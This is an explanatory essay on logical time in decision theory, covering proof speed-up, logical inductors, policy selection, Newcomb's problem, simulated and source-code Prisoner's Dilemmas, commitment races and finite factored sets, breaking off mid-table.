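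Demski's model includes the assumption that a stronger logic allows shorter proofs. In 1936 Gödel announced a theorem to this effect, now called the speed-up theorem. In the version relevant here, if we add to PA an axiom that PA does not prove, some theorems of PA get enormously shorter proofs. For any computable function g, such as g(n) = 2ⁿ or a tower of n exponentials, some theorem of PA has a proof of some length n in the stronger theory but no proof of length g(n) or less in PA.

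A later argument by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski explains why. Let the new axiom be that PA is consistent, and consider statements of the form "PA is consistent, or χ". The stronger theory proves each of them in a few lines, because the first half is an axiom. PA proves such a statement exactly when χ follows from PA together with the assumption that PA is inconsistent. If some computable function limited the saving, we could decide whether χ follows from PA and that assumption by calculating the limit and checking every PA proof up to that length. But PA plus the assumption of its own inconsistency is a consistent theory, by Gödel's second theorem, and no algorithm can decide what follows from a consistent theory that contains PA. So no computable function limits the saving.

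The theorem guarantees much shorter proofs only for some statements, so a stronger theory may not help with a particular multiplication or with predicting a particular agent. A predictor that uses ZFC gains an advantage only if the agent's choice is one of the facts whose proofs get much shorter.

In agent simulates predictor, the proof that A() = 2, meaning that the agent takes both boxes, is much shorter in ZFC than in PA. Suppose the agent searches PA proofs only up to a length M, which is large enough to include the trace of P(). If PA had a proof of A() = 2 that was clearly shorter than M, a few more lines would turn it into a proof that taking only the second box yields $1,001,000. The agent would find that proof and take only the second box, contradicting A() = 2. The shortest PA proof must therefore have about M symbols or more. A ZFC proof can use the general argument about sound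 proof systems, whose length grows only with the number of digits in M. If M is 10¹⁰⁰, the PA proof is too long for anyone to write down, but the ZFC proof only needs room for a 101-digit number.

In earlier examples, changing the proof system behind a proof-length clock could reverse the order of two facts that were unrelated or close together. Here it moves the agent's choice from after the prediction to a point where the predictor can use it. Counting only very large differences in proof length does not help, because the difference in PA is very large and gives the wrong order, at least for those who would take one box.

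### Stages of a logical inductor as times

Demski suggests that logical inductors merge the two dimensions into one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes such an algorithm's beliefs as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents on day n means that the algorithm gives the sentence a 50% probability that day. A slow theorem prover publishes theorems as the days pass. The algorithm sets prices so that no polynomial-time trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

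This requirement forces prices to reflect a pattern before the theorem prover confirms each case. Suppose the programs f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on all return odd numbers, but each takes much longer to run than the one before. If shares in "f(n) is odd" stayed cheap until the prover had finished running f(n), a trader could profit every time by buying them. The price must therefore approach $1 long before the prover gets to f(n). Where no pattern is available, prices follow frequencies. If nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents.

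Each day of the market can serve as a moment of logical time. Facts become clear gradually in this market, whereas a proof-length clock gives each fact a single date. A number's parity, for example, may become clear long before its value. This fits Garrabrant's wish to include part of a number in an agent's past and leave out the rest.

The market can also acquire some of the strength of other theories. Suppose the theorem prover uses only PA, and a trader looks for short ZFC proofs about the outputs of programs that halt. If ZFC proves in ten lines that a slow program returns 2, the trader buys shares in that claim. The shares pay out when the prover eventually confirms the output in PA. As long as ZFC is consistent, this trader never loses such a bet, so prices adjust until its purchases are no longer profitable. Later prices therefore reflect ZFC's short proofs, even though the prover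 never uses ZFC's axioms. Demski concludes that computation time and logical strength become "more or less the same".

The claim is plausible for outputs of programs, though *Logical Time* offers no proof. It is weaker for statements that PA neither proves nor disproves, such as the consistency of PA. Shares in such a statement never pay out, and a logical inductor never becomes completely certain about it. However long it runs, an inductor based on PA therefore does not come to treat the consistency of PA as an axiom, and it remains weaker on this point than a logic that does.

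The merger may also come very late. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how quickly prices improve. There is therefore no guarantee that a given predictor has reached a stage where its prices reflect what ZFC proves about a given agent.

### Deciding at an early stage

The agent-simulates-predictor problem still arises after the merger. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski has the predictor run a logical inductor to an early day m and the agent run one to a much later day n. The predictor fills the box if it assigns at least 95% probability to one-boxing. If the agent behaves consistently, the predictor eventually learns the pattern. But the agent can compute the day-m prices exactly. If it then maximises its expected payoff using the day-n prices, it treats the contents of the box as known, takes both boxes,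 and gets $1,000.

Demski's remedy is to make part of the decision earlier. On some day k, before the agent knows the predictor's forecast, it chooses a policy, a rule for turning later prices into an action. It then computes the prices of day n and follows the policy. At day k the forecast is still uncertain and correlated with the policy, so a policy of taking one box looks better. If k is early enough for the predictor to work out which policy the agent chose, the box is full.

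The trick depends on the market's ability to trust a predictor before it can check the prediction. Short proof searches apparently can't replace it. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* considers an agent that reasons in PA and a predictor that has the extra axiom that PA is consistent. If the agent always stopped early, it could prove that the predictor would find a proof of its one-boxing, and would collect the million. But an agent that can also think for longer has to know when stopping early is worthwhile. It would need a stage at which it can prove two things:

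- it is still early enough for the predictor to foresee its action;
- the predictor makes no mistakes within its own time limit, so the agent can't get the money from both boxes.

According to the comment, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it very unlikely that both are provable at the same stage. Verifying the predictor seems to take so long that by then it is too late to be foreseen. A logical inductor can learn to trust the predictor from its record in similar cases without verifying it, so there is probably a suitable stage for the inductor.

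Nobody has a rule for finding that stage. If k is too small, the prices are still unreliable and the agent may commit to a foolish policy. If k is too large, the agent already knows the forecast. Richard Ngo asked why the agent could not use an even earlier stage to decide how to use stage k. It could, but then it would need a way to choose the earlier stage. Demski called policy selection "a dirty trick" that gives no guidance on the timing.

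In another of Demski's examples, the timing is even harder to get right. A creator examines an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent finds planting a nuisance, but not as bad as never existing. Before the agent knows whether it exists, a policy of planting looks worthwhile. But if the agent's axioms describe the agent itself, or if it receives sense data at the start, it can infer that it exists before choosing any policy, so there may be no stage early enough for it to choose planting on those grounds.

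Demski accepts that each stage presents the decision problem differently, with some facts settled and others still open to the agent's influence, and that no stage is more correct than the others. This matters for logical time as a whole, because the stages give an order in which facts become known but not the point in that order from which an agent should consider its options.

### What a 99 per cent forecast leaves to the agent

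*Logical Time* argues that when an agent can predict its predictor, the predictor's fallibility prevents a loop in which each output depends on the other. An early predictor cannot run the late agent, and any other method of prediction may fail. The late agent therefore "always adds some small amount of information", even when the forecast is very reliable.

Suppose that an early stage gives 99% probability to one-boxing, and that such forecasts come true 99% of the time. Learning what the agent actually does then provides about 0.08 bits of information on average. If both actions were equally likely, it would provide 1 bit, as much as a fair coin toss.

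The late agent's freedom to depart from the forecast is worth only about $10 on average. If the box is already full, the agent can add $1,000 by taking both boxes, but if it did this more than about once in a hundred cases, the forecast would no longer be 99% accurate. Under Demski's 95% cutoff, an agent could take one box just over 95% of the time, depart too irregularly for the predictor to foresee, and gain at most about $50 on average. If the box instead contained money in proportion to the forecast probability, every departure would cost more than it gained, and the best policy would be to always take one box.

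The agent's general habit has far greater consequences. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever habit the agent has, the average payoffs are:

| Habit | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Take only the second box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 |

The 1% chance of error makes the forecast and the choice different facts, which strictly speaking removes the loop. Almost all of the practical problem remains, because one-boxing is still the more profitable habit for any accuracy above 50.05%.

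Removing the loop this way may even favour taking both boxes, the answer one-boxers wanted to avoid. On the single clock, the forecast comes before the late choice, and both depend on an earlier pattern in the choices that agents of this kind make. If the late agent holds everything before its choice fixed, it holds the forecast fixed and takes both boxes. To get the million reliably, it has to treat itself as settling the earlier pattern, as policy selection tries to do. The fact that forecasts are fallible is no reason to prefer seeing the choice that way.

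Demski extends the argument to predictors that use a stronger logic instead of a learned forecast. Such a predictor also runs a risk, because its additional axioms might be inconsistent, but this risk is unlike a 1% error rate. A consistent theory that contains PA never proves a false claim about the output of a program that halts, because it also proves the true output by tracing the program, and the two would contradict each other. So if ZFC is consistent, the predictor in the version with a search limit M is right every time, and the agent's choice adds no information to the proof. If ZFC is inconsistent, it proves every prediction, and the order of the predictor's search alone determines which one it acts on. Our uncertainty about which case holds does not give the agent a small amount of freedom in each game.

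## Single games treated as repeated games

A predictor that relies on an agent's record needs earlier cases to learn from. Demski claims that "all games are iterated games", in the sense that such cases exist even for a game nobody has played before. Smaller versions of the game, and versions in which both players have less time to think, are computations with definite results. A player can forecast its own game by working some of them out. The player is then logically later than those versions, which act as earlier rounds of the game.

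Repetition can help players cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma because they can use tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Demski concludes that agents who are aware of logical time can play tit-for-tat, and so cooperate, even in a game that happens only once.

### The chess player and the hitchhiker

In Demski's chess example, the imagined game works as an earlier round because the player learns from it. But tit-for-tat, in which players reward and punish each other, also requires them to care how their current moves affect later rounds. Nothing in the imagined chess game gives anyone a reason to play it differently for the sake of the real one.

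The hitchhiker in the desert has such a reason. Demski's driver judges faces from experience with other people. This works only because people with similar expressions tend to behave similarly. Demski places that regularity much earlier in logical time than the driver's judgment or the hitchhiker's decision to pay.

In Daniel Demski's version, the driver has already seen that the hitchhiker is lying, and the game has a history. In a logically earlier round, a hitchhiker got his lift and didn't pay. The driver learned from this. A later hitchhiker didn't expect him to have learned, and died in the desert. The present hitchhiker has to show that he has learned from both rounds. He also has to show that he won't change his mind in the car, because he will have time to think on the way, and thinking can move him later in logical time.

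If both men imagined the same history and knew it, the hitchhiker could prove his point by mentioning a detail, much as people prove they remember a real event. Daniel Demski doubted that players can always share such a history, or that they always have an incentive to. He considered it an open question when agents would want to use compatible notions of logical time.

### How ordinary repetition sustains cooperation

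In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single game, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

If the game repeats, let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. Suppose the other player uses "grim trigger", which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. The two options are worth:

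- cooperating forever: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- defecting forever: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means that δ is at least 1/2.

Tit-for-tat punishes less, so it needs more patient players. A player can defect against it once, accept one round of punishment, and return to cooperation. That yields 5 and then 0, while steady cooperation yields 3 and 3. Cooperation is at least as good if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3.

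When δ is above 2/3, however, the victim of a single defection would rather forgive it. If the defector goes back to playing tit-for-tat, retaliating makes the two take turns defecting, and the victim gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth less than the 3 per round from forgiving. Tit-for-tat therefore deters defection with a threat that a patient player would prefer not to carry out. Grim trigger doesn't have this problem, since defecting is the best reply to someone who will defect forever.

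### What replaces the discount factor

Demski does not say what corresponds to δ when the rounds are computations. The earlier versions have no payoffs, and the real game comes last, so there seems to be no later round in which anyone could punish a defection. A player who has seen cooperation in the earlier versions could defect and get a payoff of 5.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, analyse a precise version of this problem, in which two programs watch a simulation of themselves playing the Prisoner's Dilemma before they play it. If the simulated players see no simulation of their own, the only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection, because a player who has watched a simulation knows that its own game is real and that nobody will respond to its move.

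The result changes if the simulated players also watch a simulation, whose players watch another, and so on. To keep the chain finite, the device that runs the simulations has a small chance, say 1%, of not starting another each time. Players see every level below their own but can't tell whether there is a level above. Only the moves at the real, outermost level earn anything, and every player cares only about those earnings.

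The discount factor turns out to be the probability that the device runs a further simulation. Call it s. The real players see exactly k nested simulations with probability (1 − s)sᵏ. If uₖ is a player's payoff from the moves that follow k simulations, its expected payoff is

(1 − s)(u₀ + su₁ + s²u₂ + …).

Apart from the constant 1 − s, this is the total payoff in an ordinary repeated game with s in place of δ. The same thresholds apply, so grim trigger sustains cooperation if s is at least 1/2, and tit-for-tat does if s is at least 2/3. With a 1% chance of refusal, s is 0.99.

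The same threshold follows from a player's own point of view. However many simulations it has seen, it is simulated with probability s and real with probability 1 − s. If it is real, defecting against a cooperator gains it 2. If it is simulated, its defection sets off the grim trigger at every level above, and the real payoff falls from 3 to 1. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if 2s ≥ 2(1 − s), or s ≥ 1/2. The outer levels correspond to the future rounds of a repeated game.

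This makes Demski's claim precise for one kind of forecast, but the conditions are hard to meet. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to build a simulation that a program can't distinguish from reality. The earlier versions in Demski's account are smaller or involve less thinking, and a player might notice this by counting its own steps.

Cooperation would fail if players could notice their level and the number of levels had a known maximum, say 100 nested simulations. A player who saw 100 would know that it was real and defect. A player who saw 99 would know that anyone above it would defect, so it would defect too, and the same reasoning would apply at each level down to the players who saw none. Cooperation unravels in the same way in repeated games with a known last round.

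An agent could avoid this by regarding itself as choosing for every version of itself, as in policy selection. But then it already treats its forecasts as depending on its decision, so it no longer needs the comparison with repeated games to justify cooperating.

### Newcomb's problem as a repeated game

Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. The outcome of each prisoner's choice depends on what someone much like them does. This suggests treating Newcomb's problem as a repeated game as well. If the predictor fills the second box when the agent took only that box in the previous round, the predictor is playing tit-for-tat, with a full box as cooperation and an empty one as defection.

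Taking both boxes once gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 in the next round, even if the agent immediately goes back to taking one. Taking one box is therefore at least as good if δ is 0.001 or more. The agent needs hardly any patience because the second box can hold so much more money than the first.

The calculation only needs the predictor to follow its rule, so it isn't affected by the objection that the predictor, unlike a prisoner, gains nothing by defecting. That difference does make the game less like a Prisoner's Dilemma.

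A more serious difficulty is whether a game that happens once may be treated as repeated at all. Schmidt-Petri, in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, uses Lewis's comparison to argue that an agent should take one box if the problem repeats indefinitely and both if it happens once. On this view, causal decision theorists are right about the problem as usually stated. Demski would deny that any game happens only once in the relevant sense. Someone who takes both boxes can accept every calculation above and still reply that the game that pays out has no further rounds.

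### Why the folk theorem leaves the outcome open

Even if the players may treat their game as repeated, they still need a way to decide how to play. By the folk theorem, as stated in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023), an infinitely repeated game with sufficiently little discounting has a Nash equilibrium for every feasible and individually rational payoff profile. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can profit by deviating alone. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces them on average, and individually rational if each player gets at least what it can guarantee itself.

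In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting. Very different patterns satisfy the theorem's conditions:

| Pattern | Average payoffs if δ is near 1 |
|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 and 3 |
| Both cooperate in every tenth round and otherwise defect | 1.2 and 1.2 |
| One exploits the other in every tenth round, and both otherwise cooperate | 3.2 and 2.7 |
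| One exploits the other in every second round, and both otherwise cooperate | 4 and 1.5 |

Permanent punishment for any departure can make each pattern stable. In the second, a player who defects in a round meant for cooperation gains 2 immediately but loses 2 in every tenth round after that, so the pattern is stable if δ¹⁰ is at least 1/2, which requires δ of at least about 0.93. The third pattern resembles an example from Kovarik and colleagues, in which one program extorts the other by demanding an unequal outcome whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. The equivalence that allows simulated players to cooperate therefore also allows extortion.

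Demski explains the difficulty using work by Yoav Shoham and colleagues on agents that learn alongside one another. A player in a repeated game both learns from the other player and teaches it. Tit-for-tat does well largely because it teaches the other player that defection isn't worthwhile. Demski finds it hard to say what it would mean to do both well at once, and adding another layer of repetition doesn't help, since a repeated game repeated many times is just a longer repeated game.

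### What agents built on logical inductors do

The results Demski cites for logical inductors are less favourable to cooperation. Logical inductors are market-like algorithms that improve their probabilities as they compute. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* considers agents that use such an algorithm to estimate the payoff of each action and choose the best, except in rare random experiments. If the agents have similar computing power and play the same game repeatedly, their behaviour approaches a correlated equilibrium of the single game.

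In a correlated equilibrium, each player's move is the best reply to what the other players are likely to do when that player makes that move. For example, a traffic light coordinates drivers, and none of them gains by ignoring it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. Demski calls this outcome paradoxical because agents that consider only the payoff from their present decision get a worse payoff from that decision.

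Much simpler learners behave the same way. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, study players who switch to another strategy with a probability proportional to their regret at not having used it. The overall frequencies of their moves also converge to the set of correlated equilibria. An agent with access to logically earlier games therefore doesn't necessarily use them strategically.

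The inductor result requires that, in the limit, an agent can't learn anything about the other players' moves from its own move. A powerful predictor can violate this condition. Suppose an agent and a predictor each show heads or tails. The agent wants the coins to differ, but it gets a small reward if both show heads. The predictor can foresee everything the agent does except its rare experiments. The agent learns to show heads and take the small reward, but this outcome is not an equilibrium of the single game.

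Identical programs that experiment at the same moments also violate the condition, since each player's move reveals the other's. A reader asked whether the condition provably holds in any interesting case, such as with perfectly symmetric players. The theorem doesn't cover the cases that first made people want to order logical facts, so it doesn't show that such agents must defect against exact copies of themselves.

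Other learners can cooperate, including the agents described in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). These agents face one decision problem after another and try to maximise only the present reward. Each agent considers a set of hypotheses that recommend actions and promise rewards. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject it only if the rewards in those tests fall well short of what it promised. The agent's expectations must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.

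Two such agents can converge to any individually rational pattern of joint play, including cooperation. For example, suppose both normally cooperate and a hypothesis predicts a reward of 5 for defecting. If both agents run their tests in the same rounds, and no hypothesis can predict which rounds those are, each test ends in mutual defection and yields 1. The reward is 4 less than predicted every time, so both agents may reject the hypothesis. Neither agent cares about later rewards, so fear of later punishment isn't what sustains cooperation. The range of possible outcomes is as wide as in the folk theorem, but for a different reason, so the result gives only limited support to the picture of logically earlier games as rounds.

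Demski also mentions asymptotic decision theory, which he thinks does better but had produced no good general results about games. Its agent has a finite list of models, each of which predicts the payoff of any given strategy. The agent discards the models that mispredict its actual payoffs, picks the remaining model with the highest attainable payoff, and does what is best according to that model. Since a model can put the same strategy in both the agent's place and the predictor's, the agent can learn to take one box in the "agent simulates predictor" problem.

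Researchers set the theory aside for a while because they thought two agents using it would crash in Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* shows why that argument fails. If an agent always goes straight because a model predicts that its opponent will swerve, the resulting crashes contradict the model. The agent then discards it, and swerving is the better choice under the remaining models. No one has proved that the theory performs well in general, even for the restricted class of models that the writeup calls "regret-free", and the author suspected that a failed attempt at a counterexample might point to a real flaw.

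### Learning without remembering

A commenter asked why players couldn't use repetition merely to learn the best move in a single game. The players would update their beliefs about how the other player plays, but could not look up particular past games before moving. That would rule out tit-for-tat and other strategies that respond to history.

Demski replied, "If you have no memory, how can you learn?" A player who updates its beliefs still responds to the past, and its method of updating can be strategic. For example, a learner could try going straight in Chicken to see whether this teaches the other player to swerve, and then always go straight. Formally, the learner uses no memory of past games when it moves, but it has used those games to train its opponent. Demski also didn't see what situation the restriction was supposed to model.

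Daniel Demski thought there was something right in the proposal. A player might work out exactly what its opponent will do but refuse to look at some of the result, and so stay partly in the logical past. He added that limited memory could turn repeated play into a mess instead of a series of well-defined games, although he thought the mess was more like logical time. Abram Demski later suggested evolution as an analogy for how rational learners might avoid endless reasoning about one another, since selection favours strategies that do well even though no player reasons about the others.

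### Why a player in Chicken wants to come earlier

Prediction normally rewards whoever comes later, because a player who has worked out the other's move can choose the best reply. In Chicken this can be a disadvantage. Suppose a player's payoffs are:

| | Other player swerves | Other player goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −10 |

A player who knows that the other will go straight does best to swerve and lose 1. If the other player can foresee this, it can safely go straight and win 1. The better predictor loses, as in Slepnev's game, where the human writes 9 and leaves the powerful agent with 1. So a player may want to commit to a move before it knows too much about its opponent, and leave the opponent to respond.

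Two inductor-based agents might divide this advantage between them. The correlated-equilibrium post describes a case where one agent starts with a strong bias against swerving on even-numbered days and the other starts with the same bias on odd-numbered days. Each learns to swerve when the other is likely to go straight. The habit can outlast the biases because an agent that experiments by going straight on the other's day crashes. This alternation is an equilibrium of the repeated game, but the post only sketches why inductors would settle into it and doesn't specify which agent gets which days.

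### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) describes what happens when both players try to commit first. Kokotajlo uses "consequentialists" for agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. He calls them bullies because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. When two consequentialists play Chicken, the first to throw its steering wheel out of the car wins, because the other then swerves.

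Here, committing "first" means committing before learning what the other agent has committed to, regardless of clock time. Each agent learns about the other on its own timeline while it makes decisions, and it gives way to any commitment it already knows about. An agent therefore has to commit first to win, but if both do, both throw their steering wheels out of the window and the cars collide.

Agents can make such commitments without malice. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying by different standards of fair bargaining. One uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose they divide $10 and the first can use at most $5. The Nash solution gives each $5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky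 solution gives the first about $3.33 and the second about $6.67. If each insists on the share its own standard gives it, the demands add up to about $11.67, and each sees the other as a bully.

Kokotajlo argues that intelligence may not be enough for agents to foresee the disaster and make better commitments, because they have an incentive to commit early, when they have thought less and are more likely to commit to something foolish. Both agents would gain if both waited, but each gains by committing before the other. He also expects AI systems to make binding commitments more easily than people do, since they could alter their own code. He was not certain that the problem is serious.

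### Replies to the race

One commenter argued that only agents who behave foolishly towards apparently committed opponents get into these races. If two players have $10 to divide and one demands $6, the other can accept with probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so the first player would have done better to ask for half. Against a demand for $9, the acceptance probability would be slightly below 5/9. Committing earlier doesn't help the first player, because this rule makes demanding more than half unprofitable no matter when the demand arrives.

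Kokotajlo agreed that rational agents would probably do something like this, but pointed out that they wouldn't be consequentialists in his sense. The rule also relies on a shared standard of fairness. In the example with the two bargaining solutions, the first system would accept the demand for $6.67 with a probability just below 3/4, so the deal would fail more than a quarter of the time even though neither side is trying to exploit the other. That is much better than certain conflict. But another commenter observed that the second system could adopt a rule that punishes the first for its standard of fairness, and the race would then be over whose standard prevails.

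Another proposal is to ignore commitments. A driver in a blindfold can't see that the other car has no steering wheel, so the other driver gains nothing by throwing it away. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is a kind of commitment to act on one's prior beliefs whatever the other driver does. Two blindfolded drivers can still crash if each expects the other to swerve.

Agents could also make conditional commitments, with exceptions for opponents who have good reasons for their demands. But thinking of the right exceptions takes time, and the agent might meanwhile learn that an opponent will threaten it regardless. A consequentialist would then add an exception for that opponent, which is what the opponent wanted. Kokotajlo later suggested that an agent could keep thinking about bargaining in general but avoid thinking in detail about what particular opponents might commit to. This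 could reduce the damage from committing in ignorance without making the agent an easy target, but it requires the agent to recognise dangerous lines of thought before following them.

The dispute was still open in the mid-2020s. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an agent can resist such pressure by not simulating the other side until it has committed itself. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still hoped the proposal could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster, a more modest aim than preventing the race.

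## Loops of mutual prediction and attempts to remove them

In a commitment race, each player tries to settle its move before it learns the other's. Players can instead each make their move depend on the other's, and then neither move can come first in a one-way order of logical facts. The clearest example is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code.

### Two programs that wait for each other

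A program can cooperate safely in this game by checking whether its opponent's code is identical to its own, and defecting if not. But it will then defect against a copy of itself that differs only in formatting. It could simulate its opponent instead, but two programs that simulate each other never finish.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

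When two FairBots play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. If both cooperate, each is right to expect it, and if both defect, there is no proof of cooperation for either to find. Löb's theorem determines which outcome occurs. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁.

1. From the two programs' code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
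2. PA therefore proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Putting these together, PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. The programs need not share code or even a proof system. If one FairBot adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other adds the axiom that PA is inconsistent, they still cooperate, because both can prove everything PA proves.

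Real programs have to stop searching at some length k. If k is tiny, both searches fail and both programs defect. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that both cooperate once k is large enough, though one might expect the searches to fail however large k is. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold for k in even one specific proof system as an open problem. Researchers have checked this kind of cooperation in the proof assistant Lean.

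None of the earlier orderings meaningfully puts one FairBot's output before the other's. Neither program runs the other, so the order of computation doesn't rank them. The argument above proves "A and B" as a single theorem, and A and B each follow from it in one more step. Any difference in length between the shortest proofs of A and B would come from how the two programs are written. If the programs are identical, A and B are the same statement.

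Yet the outputs are related. If we replace either FairBot with a program that always defects, the other defects as well.

### Strategic time

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* (2024) accepts the loop as a relationship in its own right. The post orders decisions by what each player can respond to, instead of by the clock, which gives four possibilities for a pair of decisions:

| Relationship | Who can respond to whom |
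|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Neither can respond to the other |
| A before B | B can respond to A's choice |
| B before A | A can respond to B's choice |
| Loop | Each can try to respond to the other's choice |

Loops and Nash equilibria are both stable arrangements in which each move suits the other, but the post distinguishes them by what the players know. In a Nash equilibrium, a player who learned the other's move would not want to change its own, whereas in a loop each player does know the other's move and has chosen its own in response.

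Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 under the payoffs used earlier, but it is not a Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because either player would gain by defecting if the other still cooperated. When people choose programs instead of moves, anyone whose program defects against FairBot gets at most 1, because FairBot then defects too. So a pair of FairBots, which cooperate with each other, is an equilibrium of the game in which people choose programs.

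Some loops have more than one stable outcome. The post describes RaifBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two RaifBots defect against each other, even though RaifBot looks more generous than FairBot, because the Löbian argument works just as well with "defects" in place of "cooperates". Two FairBots depend on each other in the same way as two RaifBots, so the difference in outcome comes from which statement the programs try to prove. The post concludes that a program for predicting other programs needs information about which self-fulfilling predictions its user prefers.

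Other loops have no stable outcome. ContrarianBot defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. When it plays itself, "ContrarianBot cooperates" is equivalent to "PA does not prove that ContrarianBot cooperates", so the first statement is a Gödel sentence like G. If PA is consistent, it does not prove this statement, so ContrarianBot cooperates because it cannot prove that its opponent does.

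Randomness can turn a loop of mutual simulation into a sequence. Levine mentions programs that usually simulate their opponent but sometimes act without simulating. Suppose two programs each cooperate outright with probability 1%, and otherwise simulate the other and copy its move. A game then involves 99 nested simulations on average. The innermost run cooperates, and every run above it copies that move. Each run comes after the one it copies, so the runs don't form a loop, even though the two programs still depend on each other.

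### A coarse fact before a detailed one

Scott Garrabrant wanted to remove loops without relying on chance. In *Saving Time* (2021), a post on MIRI's site, he describes agency as a kind of time travel, because an agent chooses an action for its consequences, which come later. Newcomb's problem adds a conflict between physical time and logical time, since the predictor acts first in physical time, but the agent should not decide as though it could not affect the boxes.

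Garrabrant thought that there are several kinds of "before", one for physics and one for each agent, but that saying so was not enough. With two FairBots, each could have its own order in which its output comes first, but he thought the loop itself was an important part of the situation, and separate orders leave it out.

His proposal is to separate an abstract version of a fact from the detailed version, and give them different times:

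- In ordinary choice, the agent's rough model of the consequences comes before the action, and the action comes before the real consequences.
- In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the action comes before the filling of the boxes.
- With two FairBots, an abstract proof of cooperation comes before the detailed steps that either program goes through.

The FairBot case is easy to believe, since the proof that both programs cooperate does not use a record of either one's search. In Filan's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant gives a reason to expect this kind of abstraction in loops generally. If an agent can see a prediction of itself, that prediction has to fit inside the agent's own computation, so it must leave out some of the computation's steps.

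Garrabrant gives two reasons why Pearl's causal graphs do not allow this arrangement. An abstract fact is a function of the detailed one. For example, a full record of what the agent does determines whether it takes one box. A graph would normally show this with an arrow from the detailed fact to the abstract one, which is the wrong direction in all three examples.

Suppose we leave that arrow out and draw a path from the abstract fact to the detailed one. We can still add another copy of the abstract fact after the detailed one, since the detailed fact determines it. The two copies have exactly the same content, and Garrabrant could see nothing to stop us from swapping them. A commenter suggested that the copies differ in the role they play in the model. But then somebody has to assign the roles, when the graph was supposed to show which copy influences what.

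### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant avoids both difficulties by not using graphs. His replacement in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) starts with a finite set S of possible worlds. A question about the world, such as "does the agent take one box?", divides S into parts, one for each answer. Garrabrant calls this division a partition and treats it as a variable.

A factorization of S is a set of partitions, called factors, that works like a set of coordinates. Each factor has at least two parts, and any choice of one part from each factor picks out exactly one world. A finite factored set is S together with one of its factorizations. Three definitions then give an order:

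- The history of a partition X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose values suffice to work out X.
- X and Y are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- X is before Y if h(X) ⊆ h(Y), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains a factor that h(X) lacks.

Suppose there are four worlds, 00, 01, 10 and 11. X is the first bit, Y is the second bit, and V = X XOR Y, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Any two of X, Y and V determine the third, so any two of them can serve as factors. A single factor that puts each world in its own part also works.

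| Factors | h(X) | h(Y) | h(V) | Order |
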